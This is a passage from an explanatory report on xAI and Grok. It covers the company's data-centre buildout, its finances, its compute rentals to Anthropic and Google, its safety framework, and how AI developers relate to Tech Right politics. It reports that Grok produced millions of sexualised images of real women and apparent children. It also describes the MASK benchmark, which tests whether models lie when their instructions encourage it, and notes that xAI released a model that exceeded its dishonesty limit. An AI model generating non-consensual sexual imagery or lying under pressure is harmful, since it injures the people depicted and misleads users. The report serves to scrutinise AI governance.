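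Critics reply that Musk is replacing other people's bias with his own. In June 2025 Grok wrote in reply to a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail", said it was objectively false and promised to fix it. Counts of political violence depend on which attacks researchers include, so his objection could have had merit. But when the owner announces the right answer before showing the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a change to Grok corrects an error or just makes its answers match his views.

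Some tests could distinguish truth-seeking from a new bias without first settling who is right about politics. A truth-seeking model should give everyone the same facts, which Grok did on Nazism but not on climate change. It should judge its maker by the same standard as other companies, and xAI's models did worst on that. Its mistakes should also not consistently favor the left or the right. Researchers could check this by collecting claims with equally strong evidence, half unwelcome to the left and half to the right, and counting how often Grok rejects each kind.

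The history of xAI's corrections would be even more revealing. If the company wants the truth, it should fix false answers that please Musk as readily as answers that annoy him. Outsiders can partly check this using xAI's published prompts, but they can't see most of its training data or the rules its raters follow, so they usually can't tell which stage of training produced an answer.

Testing Grok on forecasts would avoid the argument about biased judges. If Grok predicted inflation, court rulings and election results better than its rivals, critics would find it hard to dismiss its worldview as Musk's politics. But forecasts can't settle whether abortion should be legal, which is largely a dispute about values. A commitment to truth doesn't explain why Grok should agree with conservatives more readily than with liberals on that question.

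## How fast has xAI built, and how does it manage danger?

xAI builds data centres unusually quickly, but its models have fallen behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its owner now earns much more from renting computers to rivals than from Grok. The company has revised its safety rules three times since early 2025. They did not prevent Grok from producing sexualised images of women and children on an enormous scale around New Year 2026.

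### From start-up to division of SpaceX

Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders and released the first version of Grok that November. In March 2025 xAI bought X, which gave Grok an audience and, by SpaceX's count, about 350 million posts a day to draw on. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, and in October Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI but gave no date for the change (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

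Musk controlled the buyer and the seller in both takeovers, and he kept control after the stock market listing. He holds most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, so other shareholders can't overrule him if they think the company is taking too many risks with AI. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped this status by May 2024. Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation.

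### How quickly did the data centres grow?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI calculations, working together. In 2024 xAI installed its first large cluster, Colossus, in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX says in its prospectus that the first part was running after 122 days. The first part of Colossus II, which extends from Memphis into Southaven, Mississippi, took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre.

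The comparison overstates xAI's speed advantage, because the benchmark is for a centre built on empty land and xAI started with the shell of a factory. xAI's two figures also cover only the first cluster at each site. Musk gave a more modest estimate in November 2026, saying that SpaceX could open a data centre in eight or nine months and that its competitors needed about two and a half years (Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*). If he is right, SpaceX still takes only about a third as long as its competitors.

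Companies measure the size of a data centre by the electricity it can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.4 gigawatts to 1.4 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026). It reached 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, and the company expects 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year.

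SpaceX wants to add another 10 gigawatts in 2027. *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, from the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, puts the cost at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, or $300 billion to $500 billion in total. SpaceX had $51 billion of net cash at the end of September. It would also have to find land, power and chips on a scale that nobody has managed in a single year.

### Why do the gas turbines matter?

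In Memphis, xAI could install chips faster than the local grid could supply them with power, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air-pollution permits. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP in the dispute, counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs. The turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The site is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of polluting industry.

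Local officials accepted that temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that rejected the exemption for temporary turbines. The critics had the better argument on this point, because a turbine's exhaust does the same harm whether or not the turbine is on a trailer.

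The dispute also helps to explain xAI's speed, which came partly from good engineering and partly from starting before the permits arrived. Members of the Tech Right would say this proves that permits slow useful projects, and they have a point, since a two-year wait for a grid connection helps almost no one. But the people of Boxtown bore part of the burden of avoiding that wait, and they had no say in it. SpaceX now plans a $24 billion gas plant and computing centre at Starbase, its base in Texas, and a $50 billion campus in Arizona. Teslarati reported that both had public hearings scheduled for 9 December 2026.

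### What did it cost?

In 2025 the AI division, whose revenue includes X's income as well as Grok's, took in $3.2 billion and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. SpaceX's satellite internet business, which includes Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, which did not cover the AI division's loss. The AI division also spent $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment, or 61 per cent of SpaceX's capital spending.

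The imbalance grew in the first quarter of 2026, when the division spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment, more than nine times its revenue of $0.8 billion. Its operating loss for the quarter was $2.5 billion.

AI revenue then rose to $2.6 billion in the second quarter and $7.56 billion in the third, while the operating loss shrank to $1.26 billion and then became a profit. Most of the new revenue came from renting out data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), which likens the business to a cloud provider's. The purchase of Cursor also added to third-quarter revenue.

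The division's operating profit doesn't mean it has paid for itself. In the third quarter, the division accounted for $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion of capital spending, as Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* reports, and SpaceX as a whole spent about $10 billion more cash than it took in.

### Has speed produced a better Grok?

In July 2025, when xAI was two years old, it seemed for a short time to have overtaken laboratories with a long head start. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave xAI's new model, Grok 4, a score of 73 on an index that combines several benchmarks, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 70. A large supply of chips was probably one reason for xAI's rapid progress.

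SpaceX still calls Grok one of the world's most advanced models. The main evidence in its prospectus is that Grok reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, sooner after its first release than other leading developers' models did. This claim is about how quickly xAI caught up, and it could be true even if Grok had since fallen behind.

The people who run xAI say Grok has fallen behind. Musk said so to Cursor's staff in August 2026. The New York Times reported that Mike Nicolls, the president of the AI division, told employees in November that they were losing ground to Anthropic.

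xAI seems to have built computers faster than it could find uses for them. The Times found that it used less than half of Colossus's capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. A laboratory also needs enough good ideas, data and engineers to make full use of its chips, and chips were not the main thing xAI lacked.

### Renting Colossus to Anthropic and Google

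In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus and Colossus II to Anthropic for nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). Anthropic later rented much more, and Google signed its own agreement in June. The table shows the terms.

| | Anthropic, May 2026 contract | Anthropic, with all capacity delivered | Google |
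|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 | $920 million in the filing, about $800 million in the New York Times |
| Runs until | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Earliest exit | 90 days' notice after the first three months | 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 | 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |

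The figures for Anthropic's expanded deal come from its own share-sale documents, which put the total at up to $120.5 billion, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. SpaceX's first prospectus, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog on 20 May (Willison (2026)), described the original contract as one that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX added the three-month minimum to this description in the June amendment.

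Nobody has explained why the Times's figure for Google is lower than the one in the filing. Google may pay less at first, because the contract reduces the fee if SpaceX delivers less capacity than promised, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* points out. Google's contract covers about 110,000 GPUs, so at the full fee it pays roughly $8,400 a month for each one, compared with about $3,800 in Anthropic's first contract. The two customers may be renting different chips, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic got a bargain.

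SpaceX depends heavily on Anthropic. One customer, "Customer B", provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this was Anthropic. This was about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. The AI business of the Tech Right's most famous member therefore gets most of its income from the laboratory that the Tech Right attacks most.

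In August 2026 Musk temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to internal messages that the New York Times described on 23 November. He told them that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores, and he threatened to fire anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was failing to compete. He also began asking some engineers to report weekly on how they used the chips (TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*). Musk did not deny any of this, and wrote on X that the Times was "posting the obvious as 'news'".

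The new name could have been a business plan or a way to shame the staff into working harder, and the company's actions since then fit both readings. It ended its AI companions project in September, and in November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Some of the team lost their jobs. But SpaceX also moved Tesla engineers from another project to improve Grok's core abilities, and it had just bought Cursor partly to get better training data. Both moves suggest that it had not given up on its own models.

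The exit terms apply to both sides, so SpaceX can also take its chips back, although it would lose most of its AI revenue. Anthropic may leave first, since its executives reportedly told analysts in November that they would not extend the deal beyond the second quarter of 2027. But Musk says Anthropic told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting and wanted significantly more capacity. He also says Google is interested in more capacity.

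If xAI can't make good use of Colossus for Grok, Anthropic can use the same chips to build and run stronger models, so AI doesn't slow down. Musk's fast building therefore speeds up the race to superintelligence more than it improves xAI's place in it.

### What does xAI promise to do about dangerous models?

Most frontier developers publish a policy describing which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, including xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

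xAI's first attempt was a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models. It listed tests of dangerous knowledge but left the limits blank. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent on average in their own specialities, and the best AI model of the time scored 35.4 per cent. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) the limit for Grok is "X%", with 15 per cent as an example. The company promised a fuller version within three months and missed the deadline (Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025)).

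The finished framework appeared on 20 August 2025. In it xAI (2025) covers malicious use, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI acts against the wishes of the people running it. Each danger has a numerical limit that a model should meet before release:

- For malicious use, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.
- For loss of control, it must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK.

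Numerical limits are useful because outsiders can check whether the company kept to them. But even at an answer rate of 1 in 20, someone who keeps asking may well get an answer. If a model answers 5 per cent of dangerous questions at random, a user who asks 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. The true chance could be lower, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, or higher, because a determined user can learn which wordings work.

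The limit for loss of control has a more basic problem, which is that passing MASK doesn't show whether a model would resist being switched off or copy itself to another computer. MASK first records a model's answer to a neutrally worded factual question and treats that answer as the model's belief. It then puts the model in a situation that encourages lying, such as writing publicity for a company with an embarrassing secret, and checks whether the model contradicts its earlier answer. Honesty still matters for safety, but a model that lies because its instructions push it to is being too obedient, which is almost the opposite of escaping control.

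A limit of one half is also very lenient. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety.

A model that fails either limit should not go on sale until xAI has fixed it. In an emergency, the framework also allows the company to cut off users, alert the police and temporarily shut down a system. Shortly after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that exceeded the limit on MASK. xAI treated the result as unimportant for a model meant for programming. The rule made no exception for such models, and it does little to prevent harm if the company can decide after the test that it doesn't apply.

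Anthropic and OpenAI base their safeguards on what a model can do. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, their policies call for stronger safeguards before release. This approach has its own weakness, because the company decides whether its model has crossed the line. But the precautions are supposed to increase as the model becomes more capable, whereas xAI's two limits are the same for a weak model and a superintelligence.

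xAI has revised the framework twice since then, both times with an eye on the law. xAI (2025) dated one version 31 December 2025, the day before California's law on frontier AI transparency took effect, and declared that it complied. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) follows the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies and promises to keep checking for new kinds of risk. xAI might have improved its rules anyway, but the dates suggest that regulation worked on a company whose political allies mostly oppose it.

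### Grok 4 came out without a safety report

Frontier developers usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on the tests they ran before releasing a model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's earlier warning that AI was more "dangerous than nukes". People in the industry rarely criticise one another publicly, but researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did criticise xAI.

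xAI published its report on Grok 4 on 20 August, six weeks after people had started using the model. Other companies also fell short that year. Google published its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI couldn't use that excuse, because it was calling Grok 4 the most intelligent model in the world.

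xAI's reporting has improved since then. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company reports tests for malicious use and loss of control. It also measures how much the model knows that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and how well it can manipulate people. These are the subjects that other frontier developers cover. But xAI chose the tests and ran them itself, so the card can't show what an outside examiner would have found.

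### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes, and have the bot post the result in public. Thousands of people did so, and some used photographs of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. It estimated that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million images that Grok posted over a slightly different period. The campaign group did not see the users' requests, so its total includes an unknown number of pictures of people who don't exist or who had agreed to them. Even if only one image in ten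 showed a real person who had not agreed, the lower count would mean 180,000 violations in a little over a week.

Governments acted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general opened one of xAI two days later. The European Commission followed on 26 January.

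xAI first limited image requests on X to paying customers, which the British government called insulting to victims, since it turned the ability to make such images into a premium service. On 14 January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that anyone who used it to make illegal material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He has a reasonable point about the users, who are responsible for what they asked for. But xAI designed a tool that carried out the requests and published the results, and it could have blocked them from the beginning, as it later did.

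xAI can't plausibly claim that the problem surprised it, because Dataconomy had reported in May 2025, more than seven months earlier, that Grok would undress photographs of women when asked. xAI's framework was little help because it concentrates on catastrophes. A model could meet both of the framework's numerical limits and still produce millions of these images. The company waited until governments intervened. This is weak evidence about how it would handle a superintelligence, which would pose quite different problems, but better evidence about how it responds to a known danger.

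### Who has left?

By February 2026, six of xAI's twelve founders (including Musk) had left. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as illness or a new business. Igor Babuschkin, who had run engineering, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and he spoke warmly of Musk when he left. Founders often leave young companies, so the departures alone are weak evidence about safety at xAI.

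The loss of safety staff is more worrying. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's already small safety team had left the company in the weeks before the image scandal. One of its sources said Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. The following month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. These sources were anonymous and may have had grievances. But if the team was that small, the departures would have left very few people whose job was to object to a release.

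### How does xAI compare with Anthropic and OpenAI?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against reckless AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent and xAI 18 per cent, the lowest of the companies it rated.

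Both organisations want AI companies to be more careful, so neither is neutral. But the Future of Life Institute is unlikely to be hostile to Musk, who paid for its first research grants in 2015 and signed the pause letter it organised in 2023. SaferAI's score is less fair to xAI today because it was published before the finished framework.

xAI does clearly worse than Anthropic and OpenAI, but their grades are also poor, so matching them would not make xAI safe. A score of 35 per cent leaves plenty to fix, and a C+ is a low mark for a company that may be building something more capable than any human.

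xAI's best defence is that it has caught up on paperwork. It now publishes system cards, writes down numerical limits and names the laws it follows, and the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, advises it. It has also been more open than most companies about Grok's system prompts. Another possible defence is that Grok is behind its rivals, so xAI's models are less likely than theirs to be the first to do something catastrophic. That one would disappear if Musk got what he wants, which is for Grok to overtake them.

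The grades and the framework also apply only to the models xAI makes itself. Under the rental contracts, customers own whatever they train on SpaceX's machines. Anthropic's safety policy therefore governs a large part of the work now done on Colossus, and xAI's governs only the part Musk has kept for Grok.

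## Which AI developers share the Tech Right's goals?

Some critics treat the Tech Right and the builders of superintelligence as one movement. Maréchal (2026) argues in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that the big technology companies are in thrall to a "cult". She says its believers want superhuman AI as soon as possible, whatever the consequences, and would replace democracy with rule by a few billionaires. She builds on Gebru and Torres's work on TESCREAL, and her main example is Musk, whose views she considers extreme but not unique.

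If she is right, we would expect the leading AI companies to say they are aiming for superintelligence, to want it quickly and to resist binding rules. We would also expect their leaders to fund or serve the political right. The table applies these tests to five frontier developers and to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they use.

| Company | Aims at superintelligence? | Favours speed? | Opposes binding rules? | Leaders fund or serve the right? |
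|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | In practice, though Musk backed pacing in September 2026 | Accepts some safety rules, fights other rules | Yes, Musk more than anyone |
| OpenAI | Yes | In practice, though its chief executive also backed pacing | Opposes state rules, asked for national ones in September 2026 | Its president does |
| Meta | Yes, "personal superintelligence" | Yes, with one delay over safety in 2026 | Mostly | Its chief executive advises Trump |
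| Google | Speaks mainly of AGI | Yes | Opposes state rules, signed Europe's code | A co-founder advises Trump |
| Anthropic | Yes in substance, under another name | In practice, while calling for pacing | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Opposes state rules | Its chief executive advises Trump |

Meta comes closest to the Tech Right's positions, though no company agrees with the group on every question. Andreessen has sat on Meta's board since 2008, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was never part of the group. xAI fits the political test best, but Meta fits the test on rules better than xAI does.

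### What are they building, and how fast?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. The following month Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence", an AI that would help each person pursue their own goals. He uses "superintelligence" loosely, since he seems to be describing a product as much as a level of ability.

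Google's researchers mostly write about AGI, which they said in April 2025 could plausibly arrive by 2030. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In March 2025 it told the White House to expect systems that matched or exceeded Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. A system that exceeded them in every discipline would be a superintelligence by any reasonable definition, so Anthropic's choice of words doesn't put it outside the race. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, is more skeptical. He said in January 2026 that no researcher was anywhere near able to create what he called "God AI". Nvidia can still sell chips to people who believe in superintelligence.

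The companies differ more in what they say about speed than in how fast they build. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised $122 billion to "accelerate the next phase of AI", and argued that giving people early access to AI was the quickest way to spread its benefits. But in September, Altman agreed when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier AI development to slow down.

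Anthropic's plans are hard to tell apart from those of a company that wants to go as fast as possible. It launched more than thirty products and features in January 2026. In October it filed to go public, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing includes $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

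A company could consistently hold this position, as Musk did when he signed the pause letter and then founded xAI. But it means Maréchal has a point about speed. Someone who looked only at what the companies build, and not at what they say, would struggle to identify the safety-focused lab.

### Who opposes binding rules?

Responses to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in the summer of 2025, allow a rough comparison of the developers. Signing was voluntary, but it gave companies a simpler way to show that they complied with the EU's AI law, which applied to them whether or not they signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, though Google complained that it might slow AI down in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty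 and went further than the law.

Signing the code is weak evidence that a developer is enthusiastic about regulation, since the law applied either way. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence that it opposes regulation, because Meta gave up an easier way to comply and its rivals showed that a large American developer could accept the code.

Most of the companies are more hostile to state laws in the United States. Google asked the federal government in March 2025 to override state rules on frontier AI, and Huang said in December 2025 that regulating AI state by state would bring the industry to a halt. Their practical complaint is reasonable, because a model released in one state is available in all of them, and fifty different sets of tests would waste money. Anthropic would also prefer a national standard, but Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, and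 the company endorsed California's transparency law that September.

In March 2025, OpenAI wanted protection from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, but on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, was paying for a campaign against state rules. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants one federal law to override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each.

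OpenAI's request and Brockman's donation can be reconciled, since both favour a single national law. But if Congress cancelled state AI laws next year and then took three years to agree on a replacement, developers would have no binding state or national safety rules in the meantime, and companies that liked this arrangement would have an incentive to prolong it. OpenAI's request would be more convincing if it accepted state laws until national ones took effect. Brockman also gave his own money, and some of his colleagues have supported the opposite side. Gage lists OpenAI and Anthropic employees among the funders of a group allied with the super PACs that want stricter rules.

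Meta is a different kind of mixed case. In September 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that alignment was fundamental to personal superintelligence and could become "the gating factor for scaling", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He meant that Meta might hold back a larger model until it could make the model reliably do what people asked. Days later, according to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety and security. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

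Meta's delay is therefore some evidence of how it treats risk, but little evidence of whether it would accept rules. Many in the Tech Right don't object to a company slowing itself down, and Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and do so that same month. But they object to a government being able to force a company to wait, and Meta seems to agree.

### Do their leaders support the right?

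Meta, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and Altman personally gave the same amount. These donations are almost no evidence of belief, because a company with business before the government has an obvious reason to donate whoever wins. Government service is slightly better evidence. In March 2026 Trump appointed Zuckerberg, Huang and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin to the science and technology council that Sacks co-chairs, with Andreessen as another member.

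Brockman has gone much further than most. He and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in September 2025. Altman had long donated to Democrats, and in July 2025 he called himself politically homeless. When a press report questioned Sacks's business conflicts in December 2025, Altman and Andreessen both defended Sacks. According to Gizmodo, Altman wrote that Sacks "really understands AI" and that he was grateful to have him. Altman may have meant it, or he may have been polite to the official in charge of AI policy, and outsiders can't tell which.

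Anthropic is the exception. Amodei supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose network backs candidates in both parties who want binding rules for frontier developers. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was trying to shape rules to suit itself and burden its rivals.

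Reid Hoffman, a leading Democratic donor and investor, sorted the companies differently in his reply to Sacks. Fortune (2025) quotes him praising Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI safely, and condemning unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", presumably a reference to Grok. Hoffman isn't neutral, since his firm Greylock has invested in Anthropic and he sits on Microsoft's board. Still, he saw the main division as between the AI companies, whereas Maréchal sees a single cult.

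### Where do Andreessen and Thiel put their money?

Andreessen Horowitz invested in xAI in 2024, joined OpenAI's funding round in the summer of 2025, and co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026. It also backed Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, although his approach is close to the opposite of what Andreessen's manifesto recommends. Sutskever had warned that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligence, and he promised to build nothing else until he could build a safe one.

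The firm does not seem to own a stake in Anthropic. Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* noted in February 2026 that the firm backed OpenAI "but not (yet) Anthropic", and Anthropic did not include it in a list of significant investors in May 2026.

Thiel's Founders Fund has invested in several competing AI developers. It was an early backer of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Dina (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in the fund's portfolio. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) named Founders Fund among the firms that co-led its $30 billion funding round.

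Founders Fund invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shopifreaks' *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026). The money came from a $4.6 billion fund that backed only seven companies, so Anthropic received more than a quarter of the fund. Anduril, a weapons company that fits the Tech Right's politics far better, got $1 billion. By November, Anthropic was offering shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. At that valuation, a stake bought in February would have roughly tripled in value, after allowing for the shares Anthropic issued in between.

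Founders Fund made this investment four months after Sacks's attack on Anthropic. If ideology decided the Tech Right's investments, Anthropic should have been one of its last choices. However, Founders Fund has several partners, and one of them may have thought Anthropic would make a lot of money. Thiel himself expects only modest gains from AI, and his hedge fund sold all its Nvidia shares in the third quarter of 2025.

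Sequoia Capital is another example. Doug Leone and Shaun Maguire, who both gave large sums to help Trump in 2024, come from the firm. In May 2026, Sequoia and three other firms led Anthropic's next funding round, which raised $65 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

Ideology more easily explains why Andreessen Horowitz did not invest in Anthropic, since the firm was spending millions to defeat the rules Anthropic wanted. OpenAI may also have discouraged the investment, as Altman has said it would stop sharing confidential business information with investors who made "non-passive" investments in its rivals. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the firm also owned part of xAI, whose founder was suing OpenAI.

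Investing in rival AI developers has become normal. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) counted about 90 investors that had put money into both companies, or 42 per cent of OpenAI's investors and roughly a third of Anthropic's. Venture capitalists used to avoid backing direct competitors because start-ups share secrets with their investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that some shareholders in this kind of data bought their shares second-hand from employees or early backers.

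An example shows why an investor might want both. Suppose that one of two equally promising companies will multiply its investors' money by ten and the other will go bust. An investor who puts $2 billion into one of them has an even chance of ending up with $20 billion or nothing. With $1 billion in each, the investor is certain to end up with $10 billion, which is the same average result without the risk. Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard Business School, told WIRED that few investors seem convinced that one company will win the whole market, or know which company it would be.

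So a stake in a frontier developer is poor evidence that the investor shares its beliefs. A stake in Anthropic also gives an investor little influence over the company. Founders Fund's $1.25 billion was worth about a third of one per cent of it. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

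The developers and their suppliers also own parts of one another. Alphabet, Google's parent company, will hold about 13.7 per cent of Anthropic after the share sale. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and put $30 billion into OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). It invested in Anthropic even though Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. SpaceX rents its data centres to Anthropic.

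Some of the personal connections are older than the political argument. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, received $100,000 from Thiel's foundation at 19 to do independent research on neural networks, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. These people have hired, funded and argued with one another for twenty years. Maréchal is right that they are closely connected, but the connections don't make them agree about regulation.

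### Musk and California's safety bill

Musk is the hardest person to classify. In August 2024 California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, a bill that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

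Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, arguing that developers would become liable for what other people did with open models, so companies would stop releasing them and the start-ups that depended on them would suffer. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

On 26 August, six weeks after he endorsed Trump, Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

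Musk's position on SB 1047 was closer to Anthropic's than to Andreessen's, although the bill was the kind of threat that should have united the Tech Right and the builders of superintelligence if they were one bloc. The bill would have covered xAI too, since the company had raised $6 billion in May 2024 and was bound to spend more than $100 million on a model. The cost of audits is also harder on a young company than on an established one, which counts against the cynical explanation that Musk wanted to burden OpenAI. He had also been asking for AI regulation since at least 2017, when he told a meeting of American governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation.

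Musk seems to accept rules meant to prevent catastrophe but fight rules about disclosure and copyright. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. His political spending has also undercut his stated support for regulation. He posted in favour of a bill, but the $250 million he spent in 2024 helped elect a president who cancelled Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office.

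### His break with Trump

AI had little to do with Musk's quarrel with Trump. In June 2025, days after leaving the government, Musk called Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would add so much to the national debt. Trump said Musk was angry about losing subsidies for electric cars. Trump also threatened to cancel the government contracts held by Musk's companies. In July Musk announced a new political party, the America Party, which came to nothing.

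The threat also had little effect. That same month the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Musk and Trump shook hands in September at the memorial service for the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and Musk returned to the White House for a dinner in November. He was funding Republican campaigns again in 2026, before Project Meridian gave him an official role.

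Even at the worst point of his quarrel with Trump, Musk didn't return to the Democrats or change his plans for AI. His loyalty to Trump was weaker than his right-wing politics, and neither seems to have much affected how dangerous he thinks superintelligence is.

### His lawsuit against OpenAI

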